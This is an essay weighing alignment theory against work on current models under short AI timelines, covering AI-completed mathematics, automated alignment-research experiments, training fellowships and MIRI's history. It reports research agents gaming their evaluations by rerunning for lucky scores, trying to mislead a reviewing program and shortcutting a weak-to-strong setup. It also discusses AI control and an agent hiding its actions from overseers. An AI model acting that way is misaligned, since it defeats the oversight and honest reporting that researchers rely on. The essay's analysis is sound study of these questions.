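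Even a high probability that AI arrives early doesn't justify switching away from theory if there is no good idea to implement. In 2021 Wentworth thought that engineering without better concepts would achieve very little. Anyone who still believes this should give *I* a low value, and could reasonably continue with theory even if AI had a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2028. But they should also expect things to go badly if the early forecasts are right.

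More people should reconsider the five-year threshold. A recruit who starts studying now and needs three to five years will begin to make important progress between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Ord gives AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before the end of that period, which only modestly lowers the expected value of training that could be useful for decades. Under the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, AI is more likely than not to arrive first.

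For anyone who expects AI well after 2031, the choice of research still depends on whether Wentworth or sudo is right about slow ideas. Wentworth would generally see little reason to choose different research for Ord's median of 2038 than for the expert panel's median of 2050. But in the example with two approaches, the slow approach overtakes the steady one if AI arrives in early 2039, which is just after Ord's date and well before the panel's.

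## Is unfinished theory worth anything if AI arrives soon?

The calculations so far assume that people do all the research, so a theory they can't finish in time is worth only what it produces along the way. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) dropped that assumption in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. AI systems may become capable of research some time before they transform the world, and they could then finish what people had started.

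### Nesov's case for handing theory over

One argument for unfinished theory is that it would help people direct AI systems just before takeoff, when those systems would be helping alignment researchers or working on their own. People can steer an AI towards a line of research only if they can describe that research, and they can steer better if they understand it better. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory gives them something to put in the prompt. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what alignment needs.

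Nesov concluded that it can be reasonable to work on problems that people alone wouldn't solve for decades, and to make as much partial progress as possible in the years or months that remain. His examples were decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents and goals are). Language model interpretability and AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model is misaligned) have more plausible short-term uses, so they don't need this defence. Unlike the usual case for theory, his argument doesn't depend on a substantial chance that AI arrives late.

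The worked example can include this handoff. F is still the chance that people finish in time. Let *h* be the chance that, where people run out of time, AI researchers complete it because of the work that people did. The chance of having the theory when it is needed is then

F + (1 − F) · h

and *h* breaks down into

h = d × r × (g₁ − g₀)

where *d* is the chance that someone directs capable AI researchers at the theory, and *r* is the chance that their result is sound enough to use. The chance that they finish is g₁ if they start from today's partial work and g₀ if they start from nothing. With invented values of 50% for *d*, 50% for *r* and 40 percentage points for the difference, *h* is 10%.

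| Value of *h* | Short timeline: theory wins if its payoff is more than | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no handoff) | 7.6 times the tied project's | 1.1 times |
| 3% | 6.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 0.95 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 0.58 times |

Handoff helps theory most on the short timeline, where people are least likely to finish it themselves. But the benefit depends on the difference between g₁ and g₀, and an AI that can finish a half-built theory may also be able to build the whole thing. In that case g₁ and g₀ are almost equal, and today's work adds little no matter how good the AI is.

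Charbel-Raphaël, who disagreed with Nesov, guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about 10 times less useful. In the worked example, people are 25 times less likely to finish the theory in 2 years than in 20, so a tenfold cut already allows for some handoff, corresponding to an *h* of about 3%. He didn't derive his estimate, but he argued that theory takes time away from work on existing systems and governance. He added that agent foundations might be heading in the wrong direction, and that giving it to future AIs could entrench bad ideas. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists have an interest in an argument that keeps their work relevant, which is a good reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

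AIs doing alignment research would also need time to finish the theory before anyone builds an AI too powerful to control. David Manheim, who agreed with Nesov, thought they might have plenty. Superintelligence could be a long way off even if something close to AGI arrives soon, and aligning the early systems doesn't necessarily solve the problem of aligning superintelligence. Human oversight and limits on deployment might keep roughly human-level AI under control for years and then fail with its successors. Kokotajlo's median forecast in February was a takeoff of only one year, which is very little time for human theorists but might be enough for AIs.

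### What AI has done in mathematics

When Nesov wrote in April 2025, the idea that AI would take theory further than people had was still a forecast. It has since happened in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it.

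About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, notes that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

A month earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote it in 11 days, working largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was already leading a project to formalise a more modern proof. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wrote that he had £1 million and five years, and had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. By November, a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude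 Fable 5.2 had done the same as Claude, according to Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). It took them 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Claude's plan closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof, and Buzzard wrote that mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about the theorem from the result. The result matters for Nesov's argument because AI completed a very long chain of dependent steps. Extra people can't shorten such a chain, as Soares argued, but faster researchers can. OpenAI's manuscripts are evidence that AI can also find new arguments. Together, these results are strong evidence that g₁ is high for any part of alignment theory that someone can state as a precise conjecture.

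### Definitions that no proof checker can test

Alignment theory has few such conjectures. Mathematicians had already worked out the statements of the problems that OpenAI gave its model. One of the manuscripts, for example, concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960. Soares and Wentworth think alignment is at an earlier stage and still lacks the right concepts to state a theorem about.

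Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but people have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant. Xena illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts this plausible-looking statement as valid code, but it can't be proved because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

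That mistake is harmless because the statement is false, but a bad definition can also make a statement true. If a theorist defines an aligned agent as one that never does anything its overseer has objected to, an AI might then prove that some training method always produces aligned agents. The proof could be flawless, but an agent that hides everything it does would also meet the definition, since its overseer never gets the chance to object.

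Even in established mathematics, checking definitions can take a lot of work. The computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced in October, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. When Xena's post appeared in November, Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups. By far the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 came with code that didn't state the main result. For Lech's conjecture, the code covers a corollary.

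People also need to understand alignment theory well enough to build something with it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but that much of the value of formal mathematics comes from reusing it and improving its concepts. They had little doubt that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, was correct, yet they found the written proof mostly incomprehensible. A correct proof settles a mathematical question even if nobody can follow it, but a theory of agency that nobody can follow would be much less useful to an engineer who had to decide whether it applied to a particular model.

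The mathematical results therefore support part of Nesov's argument. If AI can prove almost anything that people can state precisely, the most useful thing a theorist can leave behind is a good problem statement, and proving more lemmas by hand is less worthwhile. Wentworth's "natural latents", for example, are precise enough to hand to an AI, which could probably extend the theorems about them quickly. But someone would still have to look inside real networks to find out whether they organise their concepts that way.

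### Experiments in which AI did alignment research

Mathematics is only an analogy, but during 2026 researchers also had AI systems do alignment research, most of it empirical. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a stand-in for the problem of supervising AI smarter than people, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it possibly could.

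Two human researchers spent seven days on the most promising known methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five further days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on maths tasks they hadn't seen and 0.47 on coding tasks. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, but Anthropic tested only one idea there, with a simple scoring method.

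The researchers gave each agent a deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the agents all settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. But results got much worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested human direction more systematically in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failings of small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data). Five agents worked on each failing for up to 48 hours. They could train the model for about half an hour on one chip for each method they proposed, and a separate program scored the result on several benchmarks. For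 all ten failings, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failings. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage, because they could try roughly 150 methods while the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. More important for Nesov, in 60 further runs the agents did about equally well whether they started from a human-written idea or chose their own direction, with 30 runs of each kind.

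All the agents began with a survey of published research, so both groups were drawing on years of human work, and the result is weaker evidence than it looks that human direction adds nothing. In a single run without the survey, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, compared with 29.4% in a single run with it. Of the agents' methods for sycophancy, 98% were variations on the same published approach. These findings fit Nesov's view that today's research is the data that will guide early AI researchers. They also make Charbel-Raphaël's worry more concrete, because agents that follow the dominant idea so closely would presumably follow a bad one too.

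Benchmarks existed for all ten failings, so nobody had to work out what success would mean. By contrast, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) describes work at Meta in which an AI agent had to create a benchmark for other research agents, choosing what to measure as well as how to measure it. A good benchmark had to be valid and hard, so lower scores from the models attempting it were better.

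Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. In another run, a person asked in one sentence for a benchmark on whether authors' replies resolve their reviewers' criticisms, and Opus 5 scored 83. When the agent was given a detailed specification and a hand-picked list of sources, Opus 5 scored 66. Muse Spark, the agent's own model, scored 90, 84 and 44 in the same three conditions, so most of its drop came with the added detail.

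The results come from few runs of ten tasks each, and the detailed condition changed the sources as well as the instructions. Li and colleagues also expect the benefit of human help to change as models improve. Still, the August experiment suggests that g₁ and g₀ are close together when the goal is a fixed score, and the October one suggests a real gap when someone must decide what is worth measuring. Alignment theory is more like the October task. If so, an unfinished theory is useful to AI researchers if it provides a detailed specification, but much less so if it only offers a slogan about understanding agency.

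### Trusting the AI that does the research

Several readers of Nesov's post thought it relied too heavily on AI that nobody had aligned. One objected that it assumed an AI capable of massively speeding up alignment research would have little agency. Another replied that such an AI could lack agency, since existing AIs did. That was a fair reply in spring 2025, but the systems in the 2026 experiments choose their own methods and work for days.

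They also cheat occasionally. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it consisted of rerunning the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. In April, one of Anthropic's agents found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick it without consulting its teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these tricks, though more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

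Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research by AI could mislead people disastrously even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably tell whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they sometimes can't. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes they notice. In most sciences, later work would expose the rest, but in alignment, developers might release a dangerous system first.

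A large body of AI-written evidence can also look stronger than it is. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If copies of one model carried out all three studies and share a blind spot, that chance could be close to 10%.

Proofs have an advantage here, because a computer can check one without anyone having to trust its author. But somebody still has to decide whether the theorem describes a real AI system, and that is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues put the choice between research directions in the same category, which strengthens Nesov's case. If people can't reliably judge an AI's choice of direction, directions that people have already thought through are quite valuable.

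One commenter concluded from this that if AI assistance is close, the most valuable work now is finding ways to verify an approach, so that people can hand it over to AI, and finding out whether it could work at all. They also thought some topics suit people better, such as how to hide information from an AI. Manheim agreed that the bar should be higher for those topics but thought AI could still help with them.

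### Who will be able to direct the strongest models?

Nikola Jurkovic raised the different problem that AI agents will pursue a line of theory only if the people in charge of them choose it, or if the agents choose it themselves and are free to pursue it. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect the theory, the work will probably be wasted. He advised researchers to focus on credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help.

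Wentworth thought company leaders would hardly matter, because no company was far ahead of the others and none kept its best models private for long. Outsiders with the skill to use nearly the best AI could therefore apply it to whatever they liked. Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies control the computing power and will use much more of it for their own projects once AI automates research, leaving outsiders unable to compete. Wentworth answered that several companies had plenty of computing power, and outsiders needed only one of them to keep selling access. He also doubted that alignment research would be short of computing power.

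Thane Ruthenis could imagine all the leading companies withdrawing their best models from sale. A capable enough model might be so useful for cyberattacks that selling it would bring lawsuits and political pressure, or so profitable that the company would rather keep it in-house. Companies might also sell only to vetted customers. If progress sped up enough, he added, a 90-day lag could leave outsiders as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

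For most of 2026, events supported Wentworth's view. In September, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed an internal Anthropic model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, but from 9 November anyone could buy Fable 5.2. At $40 per million output tokens, the six billion tokens Claude wrote for the proof would cost about $240,000, plus input. That is far more than most individuals could afford, but a well-funded institute could pay it. Smaller projects cost much less. Chen and colleagues, for example, paid about $4 an hour per agent.

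The gap was wider at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model that the company called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) noted that the model behind the 722 manuscripts was also unreleased. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. According to press reports that month, both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

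Ruthenis was therefore right that fear of misuse could keep the best models off the market, and right about vetting. Anthropic already restricts Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 for cybersecurity and biomedical work, to organisations that apply and pass verification. But the lag he imagined is still a long way off. At the doubled rate of progress that METR estimated for Anthropic, 90 days brings about as much progress as six months did at the old pace. GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2, so progress would have to be about 16 times as fast as the old pace for a 90-day lag to be as large as the gap between those models.

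For now, a theorist outside the companies can do a lot with the models already on sale, and would still have them if new releases were paused. But Nesov's argument is mainly about the final period before takeoff, when the difference between public and internal models is likely to matter most. Jurkovic's advice looks better for that period than it did when he gave it. A theorist will probably have to convince someone inside a company that the theory is worth computing time.

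### Does AI make experiments cheaper too?

AI labour raises the value of general theory relative to work on current models only if it helps theory more. So far the most direct evidence concerns work on current models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write alignment training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best brought the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

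Bowkis and colleagues count both proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment as crisp tasks, and AI is making both easy. The work that remains hard is also similar in theory and experiment. Theorists have to choose definitions, while experimenters have to choose what to measure and judge whether a test result is any evidence about a dangerous system.

How much each kind of project speeds up depends on how much of it AI can't accelerate. As a made-up example, suppose AI does everything it can do 20 times faster. An empirical project that spends 30% of its time waiting for training runs would go about 3 times faster overall. A theory project that spends 60% of its time on definitions that people must still work out would go only about 1.6 times faster. If the percentages were swapped, theory would speed up more. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failings may appear only over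 days of work by an AI agent. Experiments on those failings would be slow no matter how capable the experimenter is, whereas theory seldom involves such waits.

The worked example was too generous to theory because it gave the handoff only to theory. Suppose AI researchers also have a 10% chance of using today's work to adapt the tied project's results whenever developers have changed the paradigm. To break even on the long timeline, theory's payoff then has to be about 1.2 times the tied project's, roughly the same as with no handoff. On the short timeline it has to be 4.4 times, still well below the original 7.6. Equal help from AI therefore makes little difference when AI arrives late, but it favours theory when AI arrives early, because theory is the project people would not have finished by then.

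Cheap AI labour also lowers the value of doing work today that AI would soon do anyway. Jurkovic suggested postponing engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap. By the same reasoning, a researcher who spends this year reducing a failing that already has good benchmarks is competing with agents that cost $4 an hour, and so is a theorist who spends it proving lemmas. Agents have nothing to optimise against when a failing is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so an experimenter who works out how to measure such a failing gives them something they lack, much as a theorist does by finding the right definition.

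## Is work on current models also the best training for researchers?

Someone who spends two years testing today's language models gains skills, judgement, colleagues and probably a job, and keeps most of these if developers later abandon language models. So a person who expects AI in 2050 might still start with current models, because their skills and judgement may still be useful then even though their findings will be obsolete. Ord had a similar reason for putting self-improvement early in a career.

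The training argument for work on current models matters most to people with long timelines, since on short timelines the results alone are usually enough reason to choose that work. Theorists also learn from their projects, so the argument holds only if work on current models is better training than theory, and if the skills that make it better remain useful after the current paradigm ends.

### Adding training to the sum

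Let *g* be the extra good a researcher does each year because they trained on current models and not on theory, counting only skills that survive a change of paradigm. Let *Y* be the number of years in which they can expect to use those skills before AI arrives. Training then reverses a preference for theory if

g × Y > V(theory) − V(tied project)

In the invented example, AI arrives in 2, 7 or 20 years. If the skills take two years to acquire, that leaves 0, 5 or 18 years to use them. *Y* is then 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.3 years for someone with short timelines, and 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 18 = 12.3 years for someone with long timelines. The table shows three cases in which theory was ahead, with all values in units of one successful tied project.

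| Timeline | Replacement rate per year | Theory's payoff | Theory's lead | *g* needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.015 |
| Long | 0.1 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.042 |
| Short | 0.1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.061 |

These thresholds are low. In the first row, better training only has to yield one extra successful project per 67 years of research. In the last row, it has to yield one per 16 years, which is harder but still not absurd.

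However, *g* is a difference. If a successful theory is worth three times as much as a successful tied project, then training that makes someone a better theorist also counts three times as much. If a theorist's training adds 0.01 successful theories a year in the second row, training on current models has to add 0.072 a year, instead of 0.042, to make tied work the better choice.

And if AI arrives in two years, *Y* is zero and the training is worth nothing, however good it was.

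### What carries over when the models change

Knowing which training documents best teach Claude its constitution will be useless if developers stop building language models. Skill in designing experiments that could prove you wrong, practice in running large training jobs, and a sense of which surprising results are probably bugs should stay useful much longer, and a reputation can last too. Suppose 60% of what a researcher learns is general and the rest depends on the paradigm. If the paradigm's replacement rate is 0.1 a year, it has about a 13.5% chance of lasting 20 years. The training would then keep an expected 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.135, or about 65%, of its usefulness, compared with 14% for a result that depends entirely on the paradigm.

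Nobody has measured the 60%, but in at least one case researchers' skills carried over to a new kind of system. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history of alignment researchers' part in building today's AI, recounts how Paul Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback. They started with agents that learned simple behaviours in toy environments, and soon applied the method to language models. They had to learn about a new kind of model, but they didn't have to start again. The change was fairly small, since both kinds of system were deep neural networks.

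The same history suggests that *g* can be negative. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers that several people there worked on a web-browsing model, WebGPT, because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI development. The skills needed to make a model behave well overlap heavily with those needed to make it useful, so a researcher who learns them may bring powerful AI closer. It is very hard to say how much to subtract for this. Christiano has argued that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's success, but Ngo disputes that.

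### The record of training programmes

The best-documented programme is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about three months of research. MATS reports that it has trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Its 2024 survey got responses from 72 alumni, 46% of those asked. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one said they were working to make AI more capable, though two more said so after the survey's cut-off. These answers are only mildly reassuring on Ngo's point, because the people who built WebGPT thought of it as alignment work.

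A later MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, asked alumni what the fellowship had done for them. MATS received 123 replies and analysed 106. Alumni mentioned increased research or technical skill most often, 32 times, compared with 30 for a stronger CV, 24 for professional connections and 21 for a mentor's reference. These all benefit the alumni, but for the field, a better CV may only decide which of two equally good people gets a job.

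It is unclear whether the fellowships cause the careers that follow. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group. People who apply for alignment fellowships already want to work on alignment. Of the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024, 30% would have come without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that such people would often have entered the field anyway. MATS is also highly selective. About 120 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort received offers. MATS says it looks for applicants who already have most of the necessary skills, because these take years to develop.

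Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to speed up talented people's careers, and that giving out places at random would waste scarce mentors' time when AGI may be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters had proposed the much easier step of looking up what happened to applicants who narrowly missed a place. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* made a similar comparison outside AI, using data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American fellowships. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship, and some of the difference lasted up to eight years. So a fellowship can probably change a career, though the fellows may also have been stronger candidates than the finalists.

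Even a perfect study of this kind would show only whether MATS turns people into safety researchers, not whether working on language models trains researchers better than working on theory. To find that out, someone would have to follow similar people who trained in each, preferably through a change of paradigm.

### What employers want

Interviews about hiring support the training argument more directly. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) at MATS interviewed 31 researchers, funders and leaders of organisations. They sorted technical researchers into "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and "Connectors", who develop new concepts and link theory to experiments. (A third group, "Amplifiers", mostly manage people and projects.) Nearly everyone wanted Iterators, but few wanted another Connector unless that person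 had a strong record of good ideas.

Iterators also become useful much sooner than Connectors. A capable engineer from outside the field might need six months or more of extra training to become useful. Connectors usually take a long time to produce anything valuable, because people get better at reasoning about alignment mainly by practising it a lot with others who are good at it. Iterators can also grow into Connectors' roles with enough experience, which was one reason MATS decided to favour them when choosing fellows.

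The strongest case for starting with current models is that a newcomer can help within a year and keep the option of conceptual work for later. Wentworth estimates that someone who prepares for theory first might take three to five years to make important progress. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, there is roughly a 45% chance that AI arrives within the next four years.

The interviews are better evidence of what employers need than of what the field needs. One reader compared asking organisations how many Connectors they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Small organisations often form around one founder's idea, so they have little use for a second person with ideas of their own. The report also largely leaves out theory that isn't tied to current methods, because its authors saw few openings for people who pursue it. If most employers study language models, practice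 with language models is the best preparation for working there, even if the field as a whole has too few theorists.

### Do easy problems teach the wrong lessons?

Wentworth objects that success on current models can make a researcher worse at choosing problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months working on how to get a model to reveal what it knows even when it could fool the people checking. She sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months working on having AIs debate each other. He gets small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his motivation and funding. When this happens across a field, it selects for people who work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

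A third character, Carol, glimpses the hard part of Alice's problem, has no idea where to begin, and turns back to something easier without quite noticing. Wentworth thinks that people who can see where to begin on such problems usually have about the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He has tried training people to that level and found no substitute for years of technical study. He thinks even a doctorate in machine learning doesn't provide the same general skill. If he is right, *g* is negative for future theorists, because working on language models takes up years they could spend learning the mathematics and physics they will need.

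Alice and Bob are invented, and Wentworth concedes that under his model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. One reviewer of the essay thought that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation, since it is reasonable to work where progress is possible. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Among the alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 40% had a master's as their highest degree and 20% had a doctorate, so they were better qualified than the ordinary undergraduates he describes, though presumably few were at the level of his physicists.

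Parts of the selection process he describes exist. Yams and colleagues found that funders of independent researchers preferred proposals within a few established directions to speculative new ones, and warned against judging Connectors by their short-term output. Nobody has shown that the incentives damage people's judgement rather than just determining which work gets paid for. Seeing a hundred hypotheses fail probably improves an experimenter's judgement about experiments, but it is much less clear that this helps with a question that no available experiment can settle, such as what it means for an agent to have a goal.

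### Moving between theory and experiment

If researchers could switch easily between theory and work on current models, the order in which they trained would matter less. Some do switch. Christiano wrote several papers on the mathematics of agents, then worked on language models at OpenAI, where he led the alignment team, and later returned to mathematical theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, which argues for experiments, criticised his return to theory. Ngo left OpenAI and now favours the theory of agency as a way to align the neural networks that companies are building. One of the MATS alumni described their work at MIRI as "prosaic agent foundations", and another was trying to take neural networks apart so that research on agency could "start properly".

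These cases show that researchers can move in either direction. But they include some of the best-known people in the field, and a list like this leaves out people who meant to switch and never did.

Institutions also make it harder for researchers to switch specialties. For its empirical track in 2026, MATS gave applicants a score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Within technical execution, mathematics accounted for only 7% of the total score, compared with 17.5% for machine learning engineering. If an applicant's experience was distant from the projects they applied for, MATS multiplied their research-skills score by 0.6, which could lower their total by up to 20 points out of 100. This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, and MATS runs a separate track for theory, but the scoring puts theorists who want to move into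 experiments at a large disadvantage.

Suppose a theorist needs four years of study before producing anything, and is considering working on current models for four years first. If AI is 20 years away, going straight to theory leaves 16 productive years and the detour leaves 12, so the detour has to make them a third more productive as a theorist to make up for the lost time. If there is only a 50% chance that they ever move on to theory, it has to make them 2.7 times as productive, unless the work on models is valuable in itself. If AI is 7 years away, the detour leaves no time to produce any theory.

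### Coding agents and the value of engineering skill

Much of what people learn by working on current models is engineering, and AI agents now do a lot of that. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In 2026 he moved its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that a small team would have needed a full year. He did it in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5, at times running 64 copies of the model together. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.)

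Sumner's account also describes well the work that remained for a person. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the code's common patterns, and had it try three files before running it on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the copies of Claude began interfering with each other's work, so he changed their instructions. When he found faults in the output, he usually corrected the process that had produced them and left the agents to fix the code. He decided to translate everything at once, instead of piece by piece, because he had done a similar port by hand years earlier.

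In this project, then, the judgement Sumner had gained by writing code mattered far more than the ability to write it quickly. He also had tests containing a million separate checks, none of which depended on the language Bun was written in. Alignment researchers seldom have tests like these, so they probably need even more judgement to notice when an agent has gone wrong.

Newcomers may find that judgement harder to acquire than he did. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 52 programmers, most of them junior engineers, learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who coded by hand, and the gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner,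 but that difference could easily be due to chance.

InfoQ (2026) reported that participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored under 40%. The trial didn't assign people to these habits, so those who asked questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. The trial was also short and covered only one library. Still, it suggests that a project on current models is worse training than it used to be if the trainee hands the coding to an agent.

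Employers report something similar. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. They expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, whom hardly anyone wanted in 2024, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over the routine running of experiments. These are impressions from a small number of interviews, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

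The supply of junior researchers has grown a lot. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships this year, around twice as many as worked full-time in the field in 2025. Organisations lack senior people to supervise them. An extra newcomer trained on current models therefore adds little at first, but may add a lot later if they become able to supervise others or set a research agenda. That takes years, so this benefit also depends on advanced AI arriving late.

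Coding agents shorten the useful life of some skills even if transformative AI is far away. In the calculation above, a researcher used their training until transformative AI arrived. Suppose instead that agents take over the engineering five years from now. A researcher who spends two years learning to do it then has at most three years to use that skill. For someone with long timelines, *Y* drops from 12.3 years to 2.7. In the first row of the table, training then has to yield one extra successful project about every 15 years, instead of every 67.

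Research judgement may stay useful for longer, and for now it is the better reason to train on current models. Projects in which a newcomer decides what to measure and finds out whether they were right are therefore a better choice than projects that mostly teach implementation. Jurkovic similarly advised postponing engineering-heavy research until engineering takes little effort. But if Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, even good research judgement will not stay useful for long, and anyone who starts training this month will have about a year to learn and use it.

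## What have researchers and organisations done as timelines shortened?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed course several times since 2014 and published its reasons each time. It started with general theory and ended up calling on governments to halt AI development. Other researchers with similar forecasts planned for the methods developers were already using, and a few carried on with theory. In 2026, people inside the AI companies also began trying to delay the arrival of advanced AI.

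### MIRI: from mathematics to policy

In December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced a research programme with six supporting papers. One was about corrigibility, or designing an agent that lets people correct it. Others covered how an ideal agent should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical statements it hasn't proved, and how it could trust a smarter successor. None of these topics depends on how developers build AI.

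*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explains why MIRI wanted to start so early. Developers might reach superintelligence with methods that work for reasons nobody quite understands, and MIRI's researchers doubted that anyone could then align it. They wanted the theory to exist before people made design decisions about smarter-than-human AI. They accepted that their work might prove irrelevant, but thought that making no preparations was much riskier.

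By mid-2016, MIRI also had an agenda for aligning advanced machine-learning systems. A comment under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* explained that this agenda was for a pessimistic scenario in which there was little time before AGI and the technology was not much more principled than the deep learning of the day. So MIRI was already hedging between general theory and current methods. According to *Agent foundations*, a page on a personal wiki, MIRI cancelled the machine-learning agenda when two of its researchers left.

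Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, forecast how much progress MIRI would make each year and later scored the results. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* gives his figures for five areas, on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress).

| Area | 2015: forecast / result | 2016: forecast / result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
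| Vingean reflection (trusting a smarter successor) | 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 |
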